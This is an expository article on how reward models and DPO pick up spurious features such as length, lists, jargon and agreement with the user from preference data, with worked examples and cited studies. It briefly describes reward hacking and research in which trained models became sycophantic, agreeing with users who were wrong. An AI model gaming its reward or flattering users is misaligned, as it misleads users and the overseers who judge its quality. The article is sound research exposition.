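# Spurious correlations in preference data: how reward models learn them and how they are detected

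## Preference pairs, reward models and spurious features

Developers of large language models use reward models to score text. A reward model, usually a language model with a small addition, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. It learns from comparisons in which people, or language models standing in for them, mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree with those preferences as closely as possible.

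A preference label records which response won, but not why. Winning responses may share properties that had no part in their winning, such as greater length or more bulleted lists. A reward model that gives points for length or lists will then correctly predict many of the labels. Statisticians call the correlation between such a property and winning spurious because there is no direct causal link between them.

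### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses to it, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. Most reward models treat the label as a noisy sign of hidden quality, following a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula in two steps. Give each response a positive strength, and let its probability of winning be its share of the two strengths combined. Then write each strength as e raised to a score r, which may take any value, and the probability becomes

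P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 point has a probability of about 0.73, and one that leads by 2.2 points about 0.90. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. Preference pairs therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and the score of a poem can't be meaningfully compared with the score of a tax calculation.

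To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into one number. They then choose the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing, on average over all pairs, the logistic loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.11 if the chosen response scores 2.2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.31 if it scores 2.2 points lower. The loss depends only on this gap, so a given lead reduces it by the same amount whether the lead comes from an error in the rejected response or from bullet points in the chosen one.

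Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on a learned reward: find the policy π (the language model under training) that earns high reward while staying close to a starting model π₀, where a coefficient β sets the price of moving away. The solution to that problem was already known. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving the same equation for the reward gives

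r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends on the prompt x alone.

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels the last term, so the first term can replace r in the logistic loss. A policy trained this way has an implicit reward, which is high when the policy gives a response more probability than the starting model did. The loss is the same function as before, so spurious correlations are as much a concern for DPO as for reward models. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows the connection for a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a list of features, up to normalization. For that policy, DPO reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses.

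Reward models have two main uses in training. A developer can run reinforcement learning against the score, or generate many candidate responses and train on the ones that score best. For InstructGPT, an early and influential example, OpenAI fitted a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then optimized the language model against it on another 31,000. Newer recipes rely more on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a recipe for DeepSeek's R1 that uses preference reward models in the last stage to refine general behaviour. These models remain useful where no program can check the answer, but that is also where it is hardest to notice that a score depends on the wrong features.

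The other use is evaluation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference models" for both reward models and language models that act as judges, since both can decide which of two responses is better. Evaluators combine these decisions into win rates between systems, which a spurious feature can distort if it raises the score. The feature can do more harm in training, because the policy has an incentive to produce it. This is one way reward hacking arises, in which the policy raises the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure.

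### Two ways to define "spurious"

Moya and colleagues divide the features of a response into those that capture its real usefulness, here called core features, and spurious ones. Under their invariance assumption, changing the spurious features while holding the core features fixed does not change human preferences. This assumption defines spurious features by the effect of an intervention, whatever patterns the existing data contain.

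According to the same paper, spurious features can influence annotators, and one source of them is annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses even when content quality is the same. Read literally, the assumption fails for an annotator who is swayed by length. The two statements are consistent if "preference" means a considered preference, one the annotator would stand by after checking both answers, and the label is a fallible record of it. A spurious feature is then one that predicts the label in the training data but would not alter the considered preference if it alone were changed.

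Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define spurious features in a way that does not require editing responses. The definition uses a fixed set of responses on which to check the reward model (the audit set) and a list of features to track. A feature is spurious if, among responses to the same prompt that agree on all the other listed features, the average true reward does not depend on it. Otherwise they call it structurally relevant. The classification therefore depends on the audit set and the list. It also requires that features can vary separately, which language does not always permit. In their example, a five-word response has room for only a few exclamation marks, so the number of marks cannot vary freely at that length. A feature that never varied once the others were fixed would count as spurious for that reason alone.

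Lamparth and colleagues treat the causal notion as basic and describe their observational version as its "identifiable shadow". The two agree only under strong conditions that cannot be confirmed from preference data, such as the absence of any unobserved cause that affects both the features and the reward.

Whether a feature correlates with a label does not establish whether changing the feature would change the label, a problem that predates reward models. Eisenstein (2022) illustrates this in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a toy task in which a program judges whether a short restaurant review is positive. If the reviewers mostly like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" in a given sentence would not change the sentiment. A feature can also matter without predicting the label by itself. If half of the positive reviews and half of the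 negative ones contain a negation, "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" can be equally common among the positive reviews. Neither the verb nor the adjective then predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a feature as spurious always requires knowledge of the task.

### Why length is a hard case

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no bearing on the label from features that partly determine it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. The invariance test does not work for the second kind, because changing the feature sometimes changes the correct label.

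Added length may explain a step the reader needed, or it may repeat what the response has already said. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes splitting the quality of a response into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which tends to grow with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, a response pasted three times over, which adds length but no information, had a win rate below 50% against the original. Responses padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Responses written to be detailed beat the originals, and concise ones lost to them. These results suggest that GPT-4 was not judging by length alone, but they cannot establish that people weigh padding and information in the same way.

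The instruction to "change the length alone" is underspecified, since the editor has to add words of some sort. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to lengthen responses with redundant phrasing, but their published example expands a sentence about exercise and stress to also mention jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol. A reader who prefers the longer version may be responding to the extra facts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using grade-school mathematics, where short and long answers can be equally correct. It also requires only that length not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone never lifts a wrong answer over a right one. This seems the most workable version of indifference to length, though it leaves open how to treat questions where a fuller answer is better.

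### Correlation, liking and reliance

Discussions of "length bias" or "list bias" often don't distinguish whether the feature correlates with the label, whether annotators like it for its own sake, and whether the reward model relies on it. Reliance here means how much the model's score changes when only the spurious feature changes.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the correlation in the training data, people's liking for each feature and the models' reliance on it. To measure the correlation, they took 2,500 examples from the data used to train several open reward models. When only one of the two responses had list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. To measure liking and reliance, the researchers built counterfactual pairs, two versions of one response that differ as nearly as possible in a single feature. People judged 100 pairs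 for each feature, with a majority vote of three people on each pair, and the models judged the same pairs. Averaged over five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the choice of a strong reward model, which means that people mildly disliked the features the model favored.

The average combines very different results for different features. In that study, the reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people favoured it at about the same rate. Much of the models' reliance on lists therefore matched a real human preference. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people in more than half of the cases.

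None of the three facts implies another. A feature can correlate with the label because it tends to accompany correct answers, even if annotators don't like the feature itself. Annotators can like lists while lists appear mostly in wrong answers, and the two effects may cancel in the labels. A model can rely on a feature less than people like it, as in the study, where the reward models favoured flattering responses less often than the human judges did. Moya and colleagues prove for their simplified policy that a feature can acquire weight even when chosen responses have no more of it on average than rejected ones, if it correlates with a core feature.

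### An example with lists

In an invented example that illustrates the separation, every preference pair has one correct answer and one wrong answer, and exactly one of the two contains a bulleted list. Annotators choose the correct answer 90% of the time. Unlike the people in the study above, they ignore lists, and their mistakes do not depend on which answer has the list. The correct answer has the list in a share p of the pairs. This share is the co-occurrence rate, which is how often the response with the spurious feature is also the better one, among pairs whose responses differ in both respects.

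Set p at 0.9 and take 100 pairs.

| Position of the list | Pairs | Listed answer chosen | Listed answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the correct answer | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| On the wrong answer | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The answer with a list wins 82 of 100 pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%), though nobody in the example prefers lists. Anyone who knows which answers are correct can see this indifference in the table, because the correct answer wins 90% of the time whether it has the list (81 of 90 pairs) or not (9 of 10). Without that knowledge, only the 82% is visible, and annotators with a strong preference for lists could have produced the same figure. The 65.5% in the real data is ambiguous in the same way, since annotators like the ones in the example would produce it at a co-occurrence rate of about 0.69 without any preference for lists.

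Whether this list is spurious depends on the definition. It is spurious at every value of p under the intervention test, because adding or removing it never changes anyone's choice. It is also spurious under the definition of Lamparth and colleagues, as long as correctness is among the tracked features. If correctness is not tracked, the list becomes structurally relevant at p = 0.9, since answers that have one are better on average. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature spurious when its covariance with the true reward is negligible. Under that rule the list is relevant at p = 0.9 and spurious at p = 0.5, although neither the lists nor the annotators have changed. The paper gives a similar example, in which bullet points track correctness in one domain and are irrelevant in another. But a definition that counts the list as relevant wherever the correlation is strong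 is of little help in deciding whether a reward model has learned the wrong thing.

The reward model correctly identifies the better answer from the text in only 85% of pairs, and its errors are independent of the list and of the annotators' mistakes. At p = 0.9, the list marks the correct answer in 90% of pairs, so it is a more accurate indicator of correctness than the model's assessment of the text.

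## How a superficial feature becomes correlated with the preference label

The example assumed that the correct answer has the list in 90% of pairs. In real datasets, lists can become correlated with labels in at least five ways. Annotators may like lists, good answers may tend to have them, or the procedure that builds the pairs may leave them in one response more often than in the other. AI annotators may have preferences that people don't share. The topic or the user's goal may also affect both the responses and the labels. All five can produce the same win rate for responses with lists, but they leave different evidence elsewhere in the data and need different fixes.

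### Annotators reward the feature

Annotators often can't check the claims in a response, or don't take the time to. They may then judge the response by how thorough it looks or whether it agrees with the user.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people prefer responses that agree with the user. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature raised a response's probability of winning when the other features stayed the same. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature shifted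 the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped a response win.

The regression adjusts for only 23 features, so if agreeable responses were also better in some way those features miss, the difference would appear as an effect of agreement. A second experiment in the same paper tested the preference for agreement more directly. For 266 misconceptions, crowdworkers compared a response that went along with the misconception against one that corrected it and explained why. They had no internet access, and the researchers had picked each agreeable response from 4,096 samples to make it as convincing as possible. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Their mistakes probably came from being unable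 to tell which response was right rather than from flattery, since they had not voiced the misconceptions themselves.

The evidence on formatting consists mostly of counts. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred responses and 31.7% of the others, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5% respectively. The preferred responses averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the others. The paper treats these differences as a human bias towards format, but voters who cared only about content could have produced the same counts, because the two responses in a pair usually come from different chatbots and the better chatbot may also format more.

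In a variation on the invented example, correct and wrong answers are equally likely to have the list, but annotators like lists. They choose the correct answer 95% of the time when it has the list, but only 65% of the time when the wrong answer has it. The answer with the list then wins 65% of pairs (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35), about as many as when annotators are indifferent to lists and the co-occurrence rate is 0.69. Researchers can again tell the two cases apart if they know which answers are correct, because only annotators who like lists miss the correct answer more often when the wrong one has a list. If nobody can establish correctness, researchers can show annotators counterfactual pairs instead.

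### Good answers come with the feature

A language model that gives more correct answers may also write more lists, because its developers trained it to do both. If a dataset pairs its responses with those of a weaker model, lists will be correlated with correct answers no matter who labels the data. Features can also be correlated by nature. For example, few responses are both complete and succinct, because a complete answer usually takes some elaboration (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*).

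Agreement with the user may correlate with the preference label partly because users are often right, and a good response to a correct claim will usually agree with it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated claims by whether they deserved agreement. An AI grader, which had matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items, scored how strongly each response agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. Community Alignment is a dataset with annotators from five countries.

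| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +9.8 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +7.8 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +1.1 | −2.3 |

If annotators just liked agreement, the gap should be about as large for contested claims as for valid ones. Among factual claims, the gap is smaller for contested claims in all three datasets, which suggests that some agreeable responses won because they were right to agree. That explanation fits Chatbot Arena's result in the last column less well. A good response to an invalid moral claim should push back, yet the gap there is the largest in the table, so a liking for agreement seems the more natural explanation. None of these comparisons controls for length or tone, so they can't show exactly how much of the correlation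 comes from each cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself earns reward.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether correlations between response qualities can cause problems even when annotators' tastes don't affect the final choice. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on truthfulness and instruction-following, among other things. They replaced the preference labels with ones computed from a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾. They then trained reward models on datasets with different correlations between the two scores and tested the models on new pairs.

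As the correlation in training rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, while accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Even the model trained without any correlation did almost 5 points worse on the negatively correlated pairs, so some of the gap came from the change of test data. The rest of the gap grew with the training correlation, although every label followed the same rule. Both features are core features in this experiment, so the result concerns how models divide credit between correlated features in general.

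The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, so the middle of the tested range is realistic. GPT-4 assigned both scores, and its overall judgment of a response may have influenced both, which would explain part of the correlation.

A correlation that comes from the responses should change when different models write them, even if the annotators stay the same. It should also disappear when two answers are equally good, because annotators who care only about quality have no reason to prefer the one formatted as a list.

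### Pair construction leaves a trace

Developers can also make preference pairs without asking anyone to choose, by damaging a good response and labeling the damaged version as rejected. The label is then correct by design, but the damage may have side effects that are easier to detect than the intended fault.

POVID, a dataset for models that take both images and text, works this way. Each example contains an image, a question about it and two answers. The rejected answer was made by inserting hallucinations, or statements that don't match the image, into a standard answer. Telling the two apart should therefore require looking at the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on POVID, once with the images and once without. They did the same with VLFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and with RLHF-V,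 in which people corrected the errors in a model's responses. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

| Dataset | Trained and tested with images | Trained with images, tested without | Trained and tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 82.5% | 85.4% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 84.3% | 85.5% |

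A reward model that never saw the images identified the hallucinated answer in 99.5% of POVID pairs. Length was one clue, since the chosen answer was longer in only 31.5% of pairs, compared with 59.8% and 67.8% in the other two datasets. But when the researchers balanced the lengths in the test sets, text-only accuracy fell only slightly. In individual examples, they found that the inserted material often described things the question had not asked about. A model could learn to penalize irrelevant description and get nearly every label right.

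The middle column shows that access to the images did not prevent this. Models trained with images lost little accuracy when the researchers removed the images. The shortcut failed on other data. The POVID model with images scored 60.0% on VLFeedback and 47.8% on RLHF-V, where guessing would give 50%. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the failure. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the two datasets it had not seen, while the POVID model, with about 16,000, averaged 53.9%.

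Li and colleagues also split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model judged the pair correctly. Models that were given images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on the rest. This suggests that they relied on the same cues as the text-only model, though some of the gap would appear anyway if certain pairs are harder for any model.

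The text-only test can be generalized by withholding the information that a proper judgement requires and checking whether a model can still predict the label. High accuracy doesn't always come from a trace of how the pairs were constructed. An answer about an image may be incoherent or fail to address the question, which a reader can notice without the image. Such flaws could account for some of the 85% accuracy on VLFeedback and RLHF-V, but they are a poor explanation for 99.5% accuracy on pairs whose intended difference is a mismatch with the image.

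### AI annotators pass on their tastes

Language models now label many preference pairs. Like people, they can favour a feature even when it doesn't make a response better. When a single model labels an entire dataset, its biases don't average out as the differing biases of many annotators might.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared the preferences of AI and human annotators on the same 30 pairs, each with one response in markdown formatting and one in prose. It reports that the two human annotators favoured the formatted response 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges favoured it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, while GPT-4o was close to the human figure. With only 60 human verdicts, sampling error alone could move the 57% by about 13 points in either direction, so the smaller gaps are uncertain, but the largest is hard to attribute to chance.

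Language models and people differed more clearly in their preference for flattery. In counterfactual pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial language models acting as judges favoured the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people favoured it about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically has stronger format preferences than people, but their counts vary by dataset. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, 42.8% of preferred responses contained bold text, against 16.8% of the others. In UltraFeedback, also labelled by GPT-4, the figures were 3.2% and 2.6%, a smaller relative difference than among the human votes in Chatbot Arena. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because UltraFeedback's instructions had GPT-4 score helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following instead of giving a general preference. The responses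 also differ between the datasets, so the counts can't confirm that explanation.

Judges also differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that one, from the Skywork family, lacked the length bias of the other three. According to the paper, a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences. A developer who picks a judge by its accuracy may therefore choose one with a length bias without knowing it.

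The judge's instructions can also introduce a preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for desirable values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to earn high scores from an AI judge. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy under a rubric that emphasized the value and another under a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

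After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases on average, against 36.9% for the others. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, and the average difference had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. However, the researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment also used the judge's scores directly as rewards, without preference pairs. It shows that a well-meant rubric can pass a preference on to the trained model, but not how often this happens in practice.

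If the preference for the feature comes from the judge or its instructions, relabeling the same pairs with a different judge or rubric should change the correlation. Human labels on a sample of those pairs would show which judge is closer to human preferences.

### Topic and user goals influence responses and labels

A medical expert is more likely than a layperson to ask about a specialized subject, and so to receive a response full of jargon. The expert may also prefer that response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use this example to illustrate confounding, in which a third factor, here expertise, influences both what annotators see and what they choose. A reward model without information about who is asking may learn to score jargon highly for everyone.

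Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, draw the problem as a diagram. X stands for the prompt, Y₁ and Y₂ for the two responses, L for the label and U for the confounder:

U → X → (Y₁, Y₂) → L, together with U → L.

Each arrow means that one thing influences the next. In HH-RLHF, U is the task a crowdworker received. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for things like poems and chose the more helpful response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to elicit unsafe behaviour, such as by asking how to hack a phone, and chose the safer response. The task therefore affected the label both through the prompt and responses and directly, by setting the worker's standard for choosing.

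The paper also applies the diagram to SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts and comments labeled by community votes. Here U is the forum, and the diagram has an added arrow from U to the responses because forum members also write them. A formal tone may win votes in a forum for academics because its members both write formally and vote for formal comments.

To remove the confounder's influence, Le and colleagues use a standard formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment:

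P(L | do(x, y₁, y₂)) = Σᵤ P(L | x, y₁, y₂, u) P(u).

The term do(x, y₁, y₂) means that someone sets the prompt and responses by intervention, instead of leaving them to whoever would normally have produced them. The right side of the formula weights each group u's preference by the group's share of the whole population, whereas ordinary training weights it by the group's share of the people who encountered that prompt.

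In an invented example, workers compare two responses to a prompt about picking locks, one a refusal and the other a full answer. Workers on the harmlessness task prefer the refusal 80% of the time, and workers on the helpfulness task prefer it 30% of the time. If 90% of the workers who write such prompts are on the harmlessness task, the refusal is preferred in 75% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3). If the two tasks are equally common overall, adjusting for this by weighting them equally gives 55%.

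The adjustment is valid only if the dataset records every factor that influences both sides. HH-RLHF records the task and SHP records the forum, but a user's expertise or culture may be missing. The adjustment also requires overlap, meaning that each group has judged each kind of prompt and response. The 30% in the example has to come from workers on the helpfulness task who judged questions about picking locks. If there were none, the data would not contain that number, and a model would have to extrapolate it.

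This is close to the situation in HH-RLHF. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the consequences using a version of the dataset with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the harmlessness of responses to helpfulness prompts. These labels let them vary the share of training examples in which the prompt type matched the labeller's goal. When every example matched, as in the original data, three reward models did well on matched pairs but scored just below 55% on mismatched ones. All three had access to the labeller's goal during training, so recording the confounder was not enough. Accuracy on mismatched pairs improved as the training data included more of them.

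This kind of confounding should show up when researchers analyze each topic, forum or type of user separately. Experts might often prefer responses with jargon while laypeople rarely do, even though the combined data show a modest preference for jargon. If nobody recorded the relevant group, researchers can't make that comparison, and the combined figure can look like a preference that all annotators share.

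### When relabelling helps

Whether more careful labeling removes a misleading correlation depends on where the correlation came from. In the invented dataset where annotators liked lists, and correct and wrong answers were equally likely to use them, perfectly accurate annotators would remove the correlation by reducing the win rate of answers with lists from 65% to 50%. Relabeling also removes a correlation caused by an AI judge's bias, provided that the new judge or rubric doesn't have the same bias.

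In the earlier example, where the correct answer had the list in 90 of 100 pairs, the same improvement strengthens the correlation. With perfect annotators, the answer with the list would win 90 times instead of 82. The labels were already mostly right, and the few mistakes weakened the link between lists and winning. Relabelling POVID would change little for a similar reason, since a careful annotator who looked at the image would reject the hallucinated answers again.

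If the same users relabelled confounded data, judging their own prompts with the same goals, they would reproduce the pattern. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and responses at random across a representative population, so that experts also judge lay questions and people seeking help also judge prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour. Random assignment removes the correlation between the annotator's goals and the prompt, but it doesn't change the responses. If correct responses nearly always contain lists, developers need new pairs that include correct responses without lists and wrong responses with them.

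## How a reward model learns the correlation

A reward model trained on the list example can use two sources of information to predict which answer won. From the text, it can identify the correct answer in 85% of pairs. At a co-occurrence rate of 0.9, the correct answer is also the one with the list in 90% of pairs. The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the label, and both sources improve that prediction, so the model learns to use both. Moya and colleagues calculated how much weight core and spurious features receive in a model simple enough to solve on paper.

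### From feature differences to weights

The reward model in this analysis scores a response as a weighted sum of its features.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δφ | The features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one |
| θ | The weights on the features, counted as changes from the starting model |
| β | The DPO coefficient that sets the price of moving away from the starting model (an ordinary reward model has β = 1) |
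| μ | The average of Δφ over all pairs |
| Σ | The second moment of Δφ, a table that holds the average product of every two entries of Δφ |

The subscripts c and s mark the core and spurious parts of each quantity. An off-diagonal entry of Σ is positive if two features tend to differ in the same direction.

In the list example, Δφ has two entries. The first is +1 if the chosen answer reads as correct to the model and −1 if the rejected answer does. The second is +1 if the chosen answer has the list and −1 if the rejected answer does. At p = 0.9, the answer with the list wins 82% of pairs, so μ_s = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. The answer that reads as correct wins 78%, so μ_c = 0.56.

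The loss on one pair is −log σ(βθ·Δφ), where θ·Δφ is the chosen response's lead in score. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps, and each pair moves the weights in proportion to

β w Δφ, where w = 1 − σ(βθ·Δφ).

The factor w is the probability the model currently gives to the outcome that did not happen. A pair therefore moves the weights a lot when the model gets it badly wrong, and hardly at all when the model already predicts it correctly with confidence.

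At the start of training, θ is zero, so w is ½ for every pair and the average step is (β/2)μ. Any feature that is more common in chosen responses gains weight immediately. In the list example, the list gains weight slightly faster than perceived correctness, because 0.64 is larger than 0.56.

As the weights grow, w changes. While the leads stay small, w is close to ½ − (β/4)θ·Δφ, and averaging over all pairs gives a step of

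(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ.

The weights stop moving when the two terms are equal, which happens at

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Moya and colleagues call this the linearized optimum. These are the weights that training would reach with unlimited data, provided the leads stay small.

### The weights in the list example

The list example has only two features, so it also has an exact solution that does not require small leads. The answer that reads as correct leads by θ_c + θ_s if it also has the list, and by θ_c − θ_s if the other answer has it. The loss is lowest when each lead equals that answer's log odds of winning in that kind of pair.

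At p = 0.9, an answer that reads as correct wins 88.5% of the time if it has the list and 40.9% of the time if it doesn't. These win rates correspond to leads of 2.04 and −0.37, which give weights of 0.83 for perceived correctness and 1.20 for the list. The same calculation for other co-occurrence rates gives the following weights.

| Co-occurrence rate p | Weight on perceived correctness | Weight on the list |
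|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.20 |

The annotators behave the same way in every row and never take lists into account.

The weights cross at p = 0.85 because the list and the model's own reading then predict correctness equally well. Above that rate, the model scores the answer with the list higher whenever the two disagree. At p = 0.9, it scores a wrong-looking answer with a list 0.37 points above a correct-looking answer without one. This ranking fits the training data, where the answer with the list is correct in 61% of such pairs. Below p = 0.85, a list can't outweigh the model's reading in this example, but adding one still raises a response's score, by half a point at p = 0.7.

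### Two channels into the spurious weight

The linearized optimum shows where the list's weight comes from. When there is one feature of each kind and both differ by ±1 in every pair, its solution for the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) (μ_s − r μ_c) / (1 − r²),

where r is the average product of the two differences, or cross-moment. At p = 0.9, the answer that reads as correct has the list in 78% of pairs, so r = 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56. With β = 1, the formula gives about 0.95 for the list and 0.59 for perceived correctness. These values are in the same order as the exact ones but smaller. In 78% of pairs the exact weights produce a gap of 2.04 points between the answers, which is too large for the approximation.

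Moya and colleagues call the two terms in the numerator channels. The first, mean spurious bias, is present whenever chosen responses have more or less of the feature than rejected ones on average. The second, leakage, is present whenever the feature correlates with a core feature. Their main theorem is that if either channel is present, the spurious weight is generically nonzero, meaning that it is zero only when the two terms cancel. With many features, matrices replace the single numbers, but the two terms remain.

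In this example, the second term, leakage, reduces the list's weight. Mean bias alone would contribute 1.86, and leakage subtracts 0.91 because perceived correctness already explains part of the list's success. The name "leakage" suggests the opposite, that credit for correctness spills over to the list.

Leakage can also affect the model on its own. Suppose lists tend to accompany correct answers, but annotators dislike lists just enough that chosen and rejected answers contain them equally often. The first term is then zero and the second is negative, so the model learns to penalize lists. Counting lists in the two groups would not reveal this penalty.

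### When the two channels cancel

If the model could recognize the correct answer every time, μ_c would be 0.8 and r would also be 0.8 at p = 0.9. Their product is 0.64, which equals μ_s, so the list's weight would be zero. The exact calculation also gives a weight of zero at every p below 1.

| Accuracy of the model's reading, at p = 0.9 | Weight on the list |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.78 |
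| 99% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0 |

The theorem allows this exception, which Moya and colleagues correctly treat as a set of cases with measure zero, but the set includes an important idealized case. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge only by core features, and the reward model can measure those features exactly, then minimizing the logistic loss on unlimited data recovers the annotators' weights, which are zero for every spurious feature.

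A model learns to rely on a feature that correlates with true value only if the feature also helps predict the label after the model has accounted for the core features it can measure. A summary by three of the paper's four authors therefore seems too strong. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) write in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that their results suggest these methods make AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even if no preference is mislabeled.

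Most spurious features that correlate with quality probably meet this condition, because no reward model recognizes quality perfectly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), which studies rewards for reinforcement learning agents, lists partly observed causal features as one factor that may lead a model to learn the wrong reward. Similarly, a reward model that can't verify a proof has to estimate its correctness from whatever it can detect.

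At p = 1, every correct answer has the list, so even with a perfect reading, the data can't determine how to divide the credit between the two features. Moya and colleagues tested ordinary reward models on a case like this, using comparisons in which the spurious feature changed only when one particular core feature changed by the same amount. Each training step then adds equally to both weights, so a model whose weights start at zero divides the credit evenly. They found that adding more comparisons of the same kind did not remove the spurious weight.

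### Why more data of the same kind does not help

At p = 0.9, a dataset of 1,000 pairs contains about 100 in which the wrong answer has the list. A dataset of 100,000 pairs contains about 10,000 of these counterexamples, but they are still a tenth of the total, so the best-fitting weight on the list is still 1.20. The larger dataset only brings the learned weight closer to that value, reducing its typical sampling error from about 0.09 to 0.009.

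Moya and colleagues formalize this by splitting the error that a model makes after deployment, where spurious features may occur in a different pattern. They measure how much worse the model fits preferences there than the best possible weights would, and divide the difference in two:

deployment error = shift error + estimation error.

Shift error is the gap between the best weights for deployment and the weights that unlimited training data would produce, so it does not depend on the number of training pairs. Estimation error is the additional gap caused by the finite training set. The bound on estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, apart from a small term due to regularization (a penalty on large weights).

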